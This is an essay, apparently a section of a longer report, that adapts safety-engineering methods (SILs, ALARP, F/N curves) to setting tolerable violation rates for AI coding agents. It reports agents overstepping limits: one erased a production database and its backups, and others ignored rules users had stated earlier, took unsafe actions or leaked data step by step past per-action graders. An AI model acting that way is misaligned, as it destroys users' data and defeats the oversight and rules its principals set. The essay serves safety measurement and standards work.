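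Safety engineers disagree about whether such figures are meaningful for software. Daniels and Tudor object that statistical models assume the same chance of success on every run. In their example, a program that mishandles 29 February and was started on 1 March 2016 would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure, then failed on 29 February 2020. They add that any change to the software restarts the count unless someone can justify keeping the old data. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* defends the statistics on the grounds that inputs can arrive at random, so failures can too, even though the same inputs always cause them.

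The defense is sound as long as the mix of inputs stays the same. The leap-year program fails because its operating conditions change, which could not be seen from the earlier hours. A software failure rate therefore applies to a program on a particular stream of inputs, just as a violation rate applies to an agent on a particular test distribution.

The failure rate that the required methods achieve is also unclear. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, finds very little empirical evidence that following IEC 61508 at SIL 4 yields 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. Testing alone can usually show only that the rate is below 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ per hour. Bishop calculates that if aircraft systems did fail at 10⁻⁴ per hour, a fleet flying 50 million hours a year with 100 critical systems per airliner would have 500,000 fatal accidents annually, whereas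 the actual number was about 40 from all causes.

Daniels and Tudor take the service record as evidence that aviation's methods work. In almost 30 years, no airliner was lost in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, failed to implement its requirements. They acknowledge that the requirements were sometimes unsafe. In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the flight control software followed its specification, including by pushing the nose down after a sensor failure. The record is good evidence for careful development, but it does not show an individual program's failure rate.

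### What carries over to AI agents

The reasoning from consequences applies well to AI agents. A standard for agents can set a tolerable level of harm, allow less of the more serious kinds, and divide the allowance among the hazards. If the company with the coding agent tolerates 100 violations a year across ten kinds of forbidden conduct, each kind is allowed ten on average.

AI standards can also give credit for existing protections, provided they are independent of the agent. A company with good backups can tolerate more wrongful deletions than a company with none. But backups the agent can reach should not count, because the agent that erased PocketOS's production database also erased the backups. The automotive scale for controllability, which grades how well people can step in to prevent harm, is useful too. The PocketOS deletion would probably get the worst grade, because it took nine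 seconds and left almost no time for a person to intervene.

The numbers transfer much less well. Rabanser and colleagues use aviation and SILs as models for limiting the harm agents do. They state that SIL 4 requires a dangerous failure probability below 10⁻⁵, but on the low-demand scale it covers 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴. They also say the FAA targets one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, but the FAA's limit applies to each failure condition separately. Their general point, that more serious failures need stricter limits, does not depend on either figure.

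### Why 99% compliance is not SIL 1 or SIL 2

An agent that complies in 99% of episodes fails in 1%, or 10⁻², which is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2 on the low-demand scale. A failure rate of exactly 1% falls in SIL 1 and a rate of 0.99% falls in SIL 2, but neither label would be correct for the agent.

In IEC 61508, a low-demand safety function acts only when something has already gone wrong, at most once a year, so a SIL 1 function allows less than one dangerous failure in ten years. Most of the coding agent's episodes begin with harmless work, so an episode is not a demand in this sense. At 99% compliance, the agent still commits 10,000 violations a year.

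The coding agent also has no defined safety function, because it corresponds to the chemical process that creates the hazard, not the valve that controls it. A company could add a safety function, such as a separate program that blocks any deletion outside the project folder. Suppose the agent attempts 10,000 forbidden deletions a year and the company tolerates 100 getting through. The program may then miss 1 attempt in 100, which would put it at the same boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2 if attempts were rare. With so many attempts, the hourly scale applies. If every missed deletion counts as a dangerous failure, 100 a year is about 0.01 per hour, more than 1,000 times the limit for SIL 1.

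The SIL probability also measures something different from the coding agent's 1%, which counts only wrong responses. For a low-demand function, the SIL table refers to the average share of time the function is unavailable. For example, a valve may seize in March and remain seized unnoticed until a test in June. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* points out that software which restarts between demands is always available. By this definition, its failure probability is zero even if it responds wrongly to some demands.

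### Learned behavior and shared faults

Conventional safety software can earn a level through required methods, but Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that machine-learning models largely cannot. Engineers gain confidence in conventional software through static analysis (examining the code without running it), formal proof and comprehensive testing, all of which assume that a system's design determines its behavior. A machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so a developer can follow every rule for good code and still train an agent that deletes the wrong files. Khlaaf found that equivalent techniques for such models were missing or still in development.

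Khlaaf also doubts that anyone can set a tolerable risk for a general-purpose model, because its uses and possible failures are too many to quantify. Khlaaf proposes assessing the model only within an "operational design domain", a description of the conditions it is meant to work in, which car makers already use for automated driving. A coding agent that works in one company's repositories would be much easier to assess this way than a general assistant.

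Statistical testing suits agents better than aircraft software in one respect, because an agent's behavior varies between runs and a violation rate therefore has a clear meaning even for a single task. Many agents also start each episode afresh, and Daniels and Tudor accept that a constant chance of success may be a fair assumption for simple software that keeps no information between runs. An agent's mistakes often resemble a pilot's errors of judgment, to which the FAA considers it infeasible to attach probabilities. But a laboratory can put an agent through the same task 10,000 times, which no airline can do with a pilot and a flight. The argument that an agent is safe therefore has to rely more on test results than it does in aviation, where it relies mostly on required methods.

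Tests are less informative about faults that all copies share. Relays wear out one by one, but every copy of an agent runs the same model. A violation rate of 1% might come from scattered failures, or from the agent always failing on one kind of task that makes up 1% of its work. In the second case, if the agent handled a million tasks a year and a software update made that kind of task ten times as common, violations would rise from 10,000 to 100,000 a year without any change in the agent.

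Shared faults also weaken redundancy. If an agent and a checker each failed independently in 1% of cases, both would fail in 0.01%. Two copies of one model are likely to misread the same instruction in the same way, so the real figure could be close to 1%. Daniels and Tudor cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which even programs written by independent developers failed on the same tests substantially more often than expected. Bishop estimates that using different versions of software reduces dangerous failures by a factor of 100 at most.

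The advantage of a shared fault is that engineers can repair it everywhere at once. In Bishop's model, if each failure gives them a 10% chance of finding and removing a fault, they can expect ten failures across the whole fleet before they remove it, provided they ground the fleet during each attempted repair. This model fits the program that blocks deletions, because an engineer can find and correct the faulty line. It fits the agent less well. Even after OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 not to overwrite users' changes, it still overwrote some in testing.

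## How low should the tolerated violation rate be?

The company with the coding agent can work backwards from harm to a violation rate, as safety engineers do. Suppose it accepts 10 serious losses of data a year, and 1 forbidden deletion in 10 causes such a loss because backups take care of the rest. The agent may then commit 100 violations a year. Spread over 1,000,000 episodes, that is 1 violation in 10,000 episodes, or 99.99% compliance. In general:

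tolerable violation rate = serious losses tolerated per year ÷ (episodes per year × chance that a violation causes a serious loss)

The company can count episodes from its logs and estimate from past deletions how often someone recovers the data. The third input, the tolerated number of losses, is a decision, and most of the disagreement about thresholds is about how to justify it.

Uncertainty in the estimated inputs also makes the tolerable rate uncertain. If the company knows only that between 1 in 3 and 1 in 30 violations causes a serious loss, the tolerable rate could be anywhere from 1 in 33,000 episodes to 1 in 3,300. A cautious company would use the stricter figure, 1 in 33,000, until it had better data.

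### Why a fixed percentage grows laxer

The tolerable rate depends on how much people use the agent. In the table, the chance that a violation causes a serious loss is fixed at 1 in 10.

| Episodes per year | Rate that keeps serious losses at 10 a year | Serious losses a year at a fixed 99.99% compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
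| 100,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Benefits also grow with use, so a fixed percentage keeps the harm per useful task constant. Whether that is enough depends on whether the growth comes from new customers or from heavier use by existing ones. Suppose 1,000 customers share the million episodes equally. At 99.99% compliance, each has about a 1 in 100 chance of a serious loss in a year. If the company grows to 10,000 customers who each use the agent as much as before, total losses rise to 100, but each customer's chance is still 1 in 100. If the original customers instead use the agent ten times as much, each one's chance rises to nearly 1 in 10.

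Nuclear regulators faced a similar problem with fleets of reactors. In 1988 Britain's HSE suggested that one considerable accident in 10,000 years would be just tolerable for a whole programme of modern reactors. With 20 reactors, that would allow each one such accident in 200,000 years. In its 1992 revised edition of *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, HSE chose to limit the risk from each plant instead, because decisions about new stations come one at a time and nobody knew how risky future designs would be.

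A standard for agents has the same weakness if laboratories certify one product at a time. Fifty companies that each stay within a limit of 10 serious losses can together cause 500. The standard can at least tie each certificate to a declared volume, so that a company certified for a million episodes a year must meet a stricter threshold before it runs ten million.

### A ceiling on the risk to any one person

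One way to justify a limit is to say that nobody should face more than a certain risk, however much other people benefit. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, works with two such lines. Its consultation draft, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), restates them as yearly risks of death:

| | Worker | Member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
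| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

HSE derived the upper line from the highest risk that large groups of British workers, such as coalface miners, ordinarily accepted, which it found to be about 1 in 1,000 a year. It then judged that any single large plant should expose a member of the public to at most a tenth of that, or 1 in 10,000 a year. This happened to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The lower line is roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home, a risk that does not change how people behave.

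A ceiling protects people whose high risk an average would hide. As HSE points out, a national average risk of dying while hang-gliding is meaningless, because only hang-gliders face it. Regulators therefore calculate the risk to the most exposed person, who for the coding agent would be the heaviest user. At 99.99% compliance, a customer who ran 100,000 of the million episodes could expect one serious loss every year, while most customers would never have one.

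The comparisons are weak because a miner is paid for the risk and a driver gets somewhere, whereas a plant's neighbors may get nothing. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) finds that most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, which may be why 1 in 1,000,000 is so common. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The British figures also concern death, so a standard for coding agents cannot adopt them and would need its own comparisons, such as how often businesses lose data through disk failures or staff mistakes.

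### The band between the two lines

Between the two lines, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE distinguishes a tolerable risk from an acceptable one, which people are content to leave as it is. People live with a tolerable risk for some benefit and expect the operator to keep reducing it.

Under this principle, the operator has to adopt every further safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. No court has defined "grossly". ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) starts from a factor of 10 for high risks, which comes from evidence to a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station.

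Suppose a confirmation step before each deletion would prevent 5 of the coding agent's 10 serious losses a year, and each loss costs $50,000. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify spending up to $250,000 a year on the step. With a factor of 10, the company would have to introduce it unless it cost more than $2.5 million a year. The factor shrinks further down the band, and near the bottom it may not be worth spending anything.

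The legal duty to reduce risk applies even below the lower line, where ONR normally stops looking for improvements. In a consultation document, ONR (2026) proposes renaming that line from "basic safety objective" to "regulatory focus level", to make clear that it is a guide to where inspectors should spend their time and not a target for operators. ONR also proposes raising the matching radiation dose for people outside a site from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year. Both proposals confirm that the lower line is a policy about regulators' attention, which a regulator can change.

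The principle suits AI well because safeguards improve quickly. A company whose agent meets the limit of 100 violations still has to add a cheap safeguard when one becomes available. But assessors can disagree about what is practicable, and a laboratory cannot measure practicability by running episodes. Koessler and colleagues note that critics call the principle vague and blame it for excessive caution and stifling innovation. A standard could use the principle alongside a pass threshold by having the developer list the safeguards it rejected and explain why.

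### Weighing expected cost against benefit

Cost-benefit analysis uses no ceiling and weighs the agent's benefits against its harms. Suppose the coding agent saves $5 of labor per episode, or $5 million a year. At $50,000 per serious loss, it would break even at 100 losses a year, which corresponds to 1,000 violations, or 1 in 1,000 episodes. This rate is ten times what the budget of 10 losses allows. The break-even rate is only an upper limit, because a full analysis would also compare the cost of each additional safeguard with the losses it prevents.

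Under this approach, whoever sets the standard must count what people lose when a strict limit keeps a useful system off the market. They must also put a price on every harm, and the total doesn't show who gains and who loses. If the company gets the savings and its customers bear the losses, the total can be positive even though every customer who loses data is worse off.

Few regulators have tried it systematically. Shipping regulators are an exception. They worked out from aviation how much economic benefit should accompany each death, measuring benefit by company revenues. Koessler and colleagues, who describe this case, doubt that the method would work for AI, because revenues may not capture benefits such as scientific advances. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions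 with high uncertainty and harms that are hard to measure. Lost data is easier to assess than most harms, since a business can usually estimate what it cost to rebuild a database.

### Doing no worse than the people or system replaced

European transport regulators use a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, under which a new system must be at least as safe overall as what already exists. This is intuitive because people already live with the old risk, and rejecting an agent that makes fewer mistakes than the engineers it replaces would mean more lost data.

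Comparing violation rates per task can mislead when the agent does far more work than the engineers. Suppose the company's engineers completed 50,000 tasks a year and made one forbidden deletion in every 2,000, or 25 a year. An agent that makes one in every 10,000 has a fifth of their violation rate, but it makes 100 forbidden deletions in a million tasks. Whether that counts as "no worse" depends on whether the extra 950,000 tasks were worth doing and on who asked for them.

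The consequences of each mistake can differ too. An engineer deleting the wrong folder may notice halfway through, whereas an agent can finish within seconds. A fair comparison should therefore count serious losses rather than violations. It also requires data on human mistakes, collected on similar tasks and judged by the same rules, which many companies do not have.

### Matching the best system available

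A buyer has little reason to accept an agent that violates a rule in 1 episode in 5,000 if a competitor's equally capable agent does so in 1 in 20,000. The better agent shows that the lower rate is achievable, and the standard becomes stricter as technology improves, as it does with AILuminate's relative grades. British nuclear policy also took achievability into account. A planning inspector, Michael Barnes, proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for a new station at Hinkley Point. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the general maximum but adopted the stricter figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because it was "broadly achievable and measurable".

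The best system available may still be too dangerous, which is also a problem with AILuminate's grades. The problem gets worse when developers compare themselves with a reference that changes.

Such comparisons are now usually called marginal risk, the difference between the risk with a new system and the risk at some baseline. Marginal risk is a reasonable measure for harms that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, because a developer should not have to answer for all of them. Koessler and colleagues recommend it for those cases, provided that the limit is an absolute number rather than a percentage. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill many more people.

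They also warned in 2024 that nobody had settled what the baseline should be. It could be a world without AI, or one with the company's own earlier models or its competitors'. If it also included systems that competitors were expected to release, each company could justify recklessness by predicting that the others would be reckless.

By 2026, Ziosi and colleagues found developers using several baselines, including human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which the total risk rises while each comparison looks harmless. Suppose a standard lets each version of the coding agent commit up to 10% more violations than its predecessor. If the first version commits 100 a year, the tenth update could commit 259, and every version would have passed. A standard that uses marginal risk should therefore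 prevent this compounding by naming a fixed reference, such as the company's losses in the last year before it used agents, and should also set an absolute limit.

### Permitting large accidents less often than small ones

A limit on each person's risk treats a hundred separate deaths the same as one accident that kills a hundred people, but many regulators consider the single accident worse. They use an F/N diagram, a curve that shows the permitted frequency (F) of accidents for each number of deaths (N). Koessler and colleagues report that the Dutch nuclear rule permits an accident with 10 × k deaths at a yearly probability of up to 10⁻⁵ ÷ k².

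| Deaths in one accident | Permitted yearly probability | Average deaths per year at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 |

Because the rule divides by N², an event that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. If it divided by N instead, the average in the last column would stay at 0.0001.

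HSE explains this aversion by noting that a large accident also disrupts a region, frightens people far away and raises questions about who was responsible. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, its guidance for inspectors of major chemical sites, therefore applies the aversion to the ALARP test, so that a measure's cost has to be weighed against the chance of many people dying at once. One can argue against a steep curve on the grounds that a death is just as bad when only one person dies, and that money spent on preventing rare disasters might save more lives elsewhere.

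Regulators differ widely on where to put the curve. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. For 100 or more deaths from a nuclear site, ONR has an upper line of 1 in 100,000 and a lower line of 1 in 10 million. The lower line, at which British inspectors would stop asking for improvements, is the same as the Dutch limit for 100 deaths.

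AI agents give an extra reason to worry about large accidents, because one bad update to a shared model could affect many customers in the same hour. If the company tolerates 10 losses a year that each affect one customer, a simple inverse rule would permit one loss a year that affects ten customers at once. A rule like the Dutch one would permit one such loss every ten years.

### Should the limit be on risk or on capability?

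Most AI developers tie their safeguards to capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues argue that the reasoning should start from a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. In their example, an AI system must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

They make five arguments for this:

- A risk threshold is about harm to society, so it cannot mistake a harmless ability for a dangerous one.
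- It puts different dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths, so that a company can spend its safety effort consistently.
- It attaches a consequence to risk estimates that a company might otherwise produce and ignore.
- A company that sets its limit in advance cannot decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.
- It leaves the company free to find better safeguards, where a detailed rule might lock in poor ones.

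Koessler and colleagues' main reservation is that nobody can yet estimate the risks of advanced AI reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, the worst outcomes are rare, and companies and governments each hold information that the other lacks. A strict limit on risk also gives companies a motive to produce low estimates. Because AI has so many uses, someone must decide which of its effects count, and people disagree about how to value a life or how cautious to be. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies base decisions mainly on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to help set them. Risk thresholds could play a larger part if risk estimates improve.

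To set a capability threshold, a company first sets the tolerable risk, then maps the routes by which a model could cause harm, and then finds the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. Without the first two steps, a capability threshold shows only that harm is possible. Ziosi and colleagues make the same criticism of current practice, and point to newer proposals that use numerical risk tiers and models of specific scenarios to connect capability limits to harm.

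The harm budget for the coding agent follows the same steps, with a violation rate in place of a capability. The tolerable risk is 10 serious losses, the route to harm is a forbidden deletion that nobody can undo, and the violation rate is the indicator that a laboratory can measure. Once the agent is in use, the company can also monitor a second indicator, the share of violations that cause a serious loss. If backups deteriorate and that share rises from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5, the tolerable violation rate falls to 1 in 20,000. Nuclear regulators in many countries also use an intermediate indicator. They judge reactors by the estimated frequency of core damage, which happens before any release of radiation.

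The reservation about estimates matters more for some harms than others. An agent that makes 100 forbidden deletions a year will soon provide the data to check whether 1 in 10 is the right share, but no such data exist for an AI-assisted pandemic. ONR does not apply its numerical framework to security, because an intelligent adversary plans around defenses and does not strike at a stable rate. The figure of 1 in 10,000 should likewise cover only the coding agent's mistakes in ordinary use, not what it does after an attacker plants instructions in its files.

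### Who should decide?

The developer knows the agent best but profits from releasing it, and other people bear part of the harm. For that reason, Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to set the limit, and think companies should set it only until regulators do. A standards committee is well placed to define an episode or a test method, but its technical skill gives it no special authority to decide how many people may lose their data.

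Regulators have their own bias toward caution, because they take the blame for accidents but get little credit for useful plants that open on time. Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, blames this imbalance for overcautious and costly decisions in Britain, and recommends that the government, not individual regulators, define tolerable risk. ONR intends to revise its risk framework after a government expert panel on tolerable risk has reported. HSE took a similar view in 1992, when it left Parliament and the public to weigh nuclear power's benefits against its risks. It held that the people who bear the risk should make these judgments, and that experts should give them the best available advice.

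People exposed to an AI agent are harder to consult than the neighbors of a power station, because many don't know they are exposed. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals for panels that include the public, but find that methods for involving affected people remain limited.

The tolerated rate can reasonably depend on who bears the harm. HSE gives the example of a dam, which endangers the people living near it while most of the benefit goes to people further away. If the coding agent can delete only the company's own files, the company can choose its own budget, much as AIUC's standard lets the organization that deploys an agent decide which risks to accept. If the files belong to customers, those customers should at least see the budget before they sign a contract. If a deletion could cut off a hospital or a payment system, the people harmed have not signed any contract, so a public authority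 should set the limit.

A numerical limit rests on a value judgment, and some people distrust such limits because a figure such as 99.99% looks like a technical finding. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that the ethical view behind a limit is rarely explicit. But a company that releases an agent without a limit has made the same judgment and given outsiders no figure to dispute. Outsiders can question a limit more easily when the standard publishes more of the calculation behind it. A customer can do little with "99.99% of episodes", but one who is told that the company expects 10 serious losses a year among its 1,000 customers can ask why it is not 5, or who will pay for them.

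## Should violations be counted per action, per episode or per hour?

The company's limit for the coding agent, 1 violation in 10,000 episodes, follows from its budget of 10 serious losses a year. The company could convert this limit to a very different number per action or per hour, but the conversion would hold only while the agent's work stayed the same. The choice of unit therefore determines which changes in that work can loosen the limit without anyone noticing.

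### Converting one rate into another

Suppose the agent breaks the rule with probability q at every action, whatever happened earlier in the episode. An action is then clean with probability 1 − q, two actions are both clean with probability (1 − q)², and all n actions of an episode are clean with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. It follows that:

chance of at least one violation in an episode = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

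The coding agent performs about 200 actions per episode, so 99% compliance per action leaves only 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, of its episodes clean.

| Compliance per action | Clean episodes | Violating episodes in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 13% | 866,000 |
| 99.9% | 82% | 181,000 |
| 99.99% | 98% | 19,800 |
| 99.999% | 99.8% | 2,000 |
| 99.99995% | 99.99% | 100 |

The last row is the company's limit. A rate of 1 in 10,000 episodes requires a rate of about 1 in 2,000,000 actions.

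When violations are rare, multiplying q by n gives almost the same probability as the full formula. At 99% compliance over 200 actions, it gives 200 × 0.01 = 2, which is the average number of violations per episode and cannot be a probability. A standard has to state whether it limits violations or episodes that contain at least one, because an agent that wipes 50 folders in one episode adds 50 to the first count and 1 to the second.

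The hourly rate depends on how long episodes take. If they average 30 minutes, the agent works 500,000 hours a year, and 100 violations come to one per 5,000 hours.

### How each unit can mislead

A per-action violation rate falls when the agent takes more harmless actions. Suppose an update makes the agent read files in small pieces, so that an episode takes 2,000 actions instead of 200. If the agent makes as many forbidden deletions per episode as before, its per-action rate falls tenfold, but customers lose just as much data.

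Shorter episodes lower an agent's per-episode violation rate. At 1 violation in 2,000,000 actions, an agent tested on episodes of 20 actions has a rate of 1 in 100,000 episodes, a tenth of its rate on its usual work. A developer could get the same reduction by splitting each job into ten episodes. Longer episodes raise the rate. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls are to do with software engineering* reports that Anthropic's Claude Code went from working autonomously for under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes within three months, though this probably describes its longest stretches of work. If the coding agent's episodes doubled to 400 actions and its per-action rate stayed the same, its per-episode rate would double to 1 in 5,000.

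An hourly violation rate depends on how fast the agent works. An agent that does the same work with the same violations in half the time has twice the hourly rate, and an agent that spends half its time waiting for a slow server looks safer than it is.

All three units also fail to account for how often the agent had a chance to break the rule. Adding tasks in empty folders, where the agent has no such chance, lowers the violation rate per action, per episode and per hour.

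### Counting opportunities

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, count safety-critical opportunities instead. They study agents that overlook a safety rule the user stated many turns earlier. If the probability of a violation, given everything that has happened so far, is at least ε at every opportunity until the first violation, then the chance of at least one violation in n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. This formula has the same form as the one for actions but does not require independence, because ε is a lower bound whatever happened earlier. Shen and colleagues stress that n is the number of opportunities, "not the raw number of dialogue turns".

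A pass threshold needs the reverse of this bound, which follows from the same argument. If the probability of a violation is at most ε at every opportunity, whatever came before, the chance of at least one violation in n opportunities is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. The hard part is showing that the probability is at most ε after every history, including the unusual ones.

Their experiment shows how much an agent's history can affect its safety. In each of 103 scenarios, a user gives the agent a rule, such as asking for approval before deleting any email, and later returns to the task. The researchers varied the length of the conversation in between and whether the user restated the rule. GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely in 1.0% of runs after a short conversation, with or without a reminder, and in 1.0% after a long conversation with a reminder. It did so in 12.4% of runs after a long conversation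 without a reminder. The long conversations had only about 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words), far fewer than a coding agent can accumulate in a working session. A laboratory that tests every opportunity near the start of an episode would therefore miss most of this risk.

Violation rates also depend on the kind of opportunity. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how agents act when a task carries risk, frontier models acted unsafely in 5.4% to 7.4% of cases where they could fulfill the request safely and in 26.8% to 40.0% of cases where they could not. All 20 models tested acted unsafely more often in the second kind of case. A rate per opportunity therefore needs to be broken down by kind, with the kinds weighted to match real use in the same way as test episodes.

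For the coding agent, suppose an average episode contains two points at which the agent could plausibly destroy data outside its task. The limit of 100 violations a year then allows 1 in 20,000 opportunities. In general:

violations per year = episodes × opportunities per episode × violations per opportunity

A standard should limit violations per episode, not just violations per opportunity, because an agent can influence how many opportunities it meets. An agent that stays in its project folder might meet 2 opportunities per episode and violate the rule at 1 in 20,000 of them. Another agent that also explores shared folders might meet 10 per episode and violate the rule at 1 in 50,000. The second agent has a lower violation rate per opportunity but commits twice as many violations per episode.

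Opportunities are also harder to count than actions. A program can search the logs for commands that delete or overwrite files, but it won't find cases where an agent came across a colleague's notes and left them alone. In a test, the evaluator can plant the opportunities and count them. In real use, the company has to estimate the number, for example by having people review a sample of episodes.

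### When violations cluster

Mistakes within an episode are rarely independent. If the agent misunderstands which folder the user meant, it may delete every file in the wrong one. Clustering like this means fewer episodes contain a violation for the same average rate per action. If each episode has 200 actions and the rate is 1% per action, independent violations would affect 87% of episodes. If the agent instead broke the rule at every action in a few episodes and never in the others, 1% of episodes would contain a violation.

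No matter how violations cluster, n × q is still an upper bound on the share of episodes with at least one violation, because that share cannot exceed the average number of violations per episode. If episodes average 200 actions, an agent with a true average of 1 violation in 2,000,000 actions therefore meets the limit of 1 in 10,000 episodes.

Episodes can also affect one another if the agent remembers earlier work. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) ran agents with and without persistent memory on the same sequence of emails, none of them written as an attack. The agents with memory accumulated more violations. A laboratory that wipes the memory before each episode is then testing a safer system than the one customers use. (Correlated episodes also reduce what a test of a given size can prove, which is a matter of sample size.)

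### Does the risk change as an episode goes on?

The hazard rate is the chance of a failure at the next moment, given none so far. If the hazard rate for violations is constant, a laboratory can test short episodes and calculate the violation rate for long ones. The calculated rate will be too low if the hazard rate rises as an episode goes on, and too high if it falls.

Most of the evidence on agents' hazards concerns failure at a task, not safety violations. It comes from METR, which compares how often agents complete tasks with how long people need for them. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant hazard per minute of human working time fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve. Each agent then has a half-life, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time:

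chance of success = 0.5^(task length ÷ half-life)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks, and 99% of tasks that take about 52 seconds. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many steps and that failing any one step fails the whole task.

Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which has a shape parameter k. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that k was below 1 for every model and mostly near 0.6. With k at 0.6, an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks reaches 99% success only on tasks of about 3 seconds. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and puts the task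 length for 99% success about 20 times higher. Ord concludes that the data are insufficient to choose between the two curves. A curve fitted around 50% success is therefore unreliable for estimating the task length at 99% success, and even less reliable at 99.99%.

The apparent decline may also come from mixing tasks with different hazards. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant hazard of 10% per step and the other half a constant hazard of 1%. The average hazard at the first step is 5.5%. After 20 steps the agent has failed at most of the high-hazard tasks, so the tasks still running are mainly low-hazard ones, and the average has dropped to 2.2%. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

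Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like those fitted to METR's results cannot rule out a hazard that rises within each task. Repeated runs are more informative. If the hazard is constant, an agent should be as likely to succeed twice at a 30-minute task as once at a comparable 60-minute task, because the total risk is the same. If the hazard falls during a task, the single task with the same chance of success is longer than 60 minutes, and if the hazard rises, it is shorter.

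When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no model showed a clear decline. The results suggested a rising hazard for all five frontier models in the older of two data releases. In the newer release, they suggested a rising hazard for nine of ten frontier models in the main analysis, but for none when he used only tasks that people had been timed on. The method assumes that runs of a task are independent or at least come from separate batches, that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that METR's type of curve is right. Even a rising estimate could mean only that long tasks are harder for agents than human working time suggests. As of late 2026, it is unsettled whether agents' hazard of failure rises or falls during a task.

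Results about task failure would not settle how to count violations. An agent can fail a task without causing harm, and the unsafe completions that Shen and colleagues counted were all in tasks the agent finished.

### How violations build up

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026), an experiment on broken commitments, found most of the risk near the start. Agents played a version of the marshmallow test, in which they could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. Over 84,540 runs, 6.2% of agents took the small reward at the start and 17.6% took it at some point. If the risk had stayed at 6.2% per step, 72% would have taken it. But the runs pooled eight models and many assigned personas, such as a child who craves sweets, so the rate may have fallen only because the agents most likely to take the reward did so early.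 The models were also small or old, and taking the reward harmed nobody.

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, found risk building up instead. They ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks, collecting 357 runs. After each step they classified the agent's situation by the most sensitive data it had seen, the most powerful tool it had used and whether its actions were reversible. These three features determined one of five risk levels, and the researchers estimated how often an agent moved from one level to another in a single step:

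| From | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | – | – |
| Mild | – | 74% | 13% | under 1% | 13% |
| Elevated | – | – | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | – | – | – | 93% | 7% |

An agent that starts at "safe" cannot reach a violation in one step because each violation needs a combination of actions, such as reading customer records and then sending an external email. According to the table, its chance of having reached one is about 5% after two steps and 12% after three. Neither reading the records nor sending the email breaks the rule alone, so a grader who judges actions one at a time can approve every step of a data leak.

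The risk also depended heavily on the type of task. In communication tasks, an agent at the "mild" level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps, but in system administration and debugging the chance stayed below 5% whatever level the agent started from. An average over all steps would therefore not describe either kind of work accurately.

These figures are probably too high for communication tasks. Dhodapkar and Pishori labeled most steps by the tool the agent called, so an email sent after reading sensitive data could count as a violation even if the agent had removed the sensitive parts. They also conclude that every agent eventually violates safety if it runs unsupervised forever, but this follows from a model in which risk can rise but never fall. A standard needs the chance of a violation within an episode of realistic length.

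### Safe every time or safe at least once?

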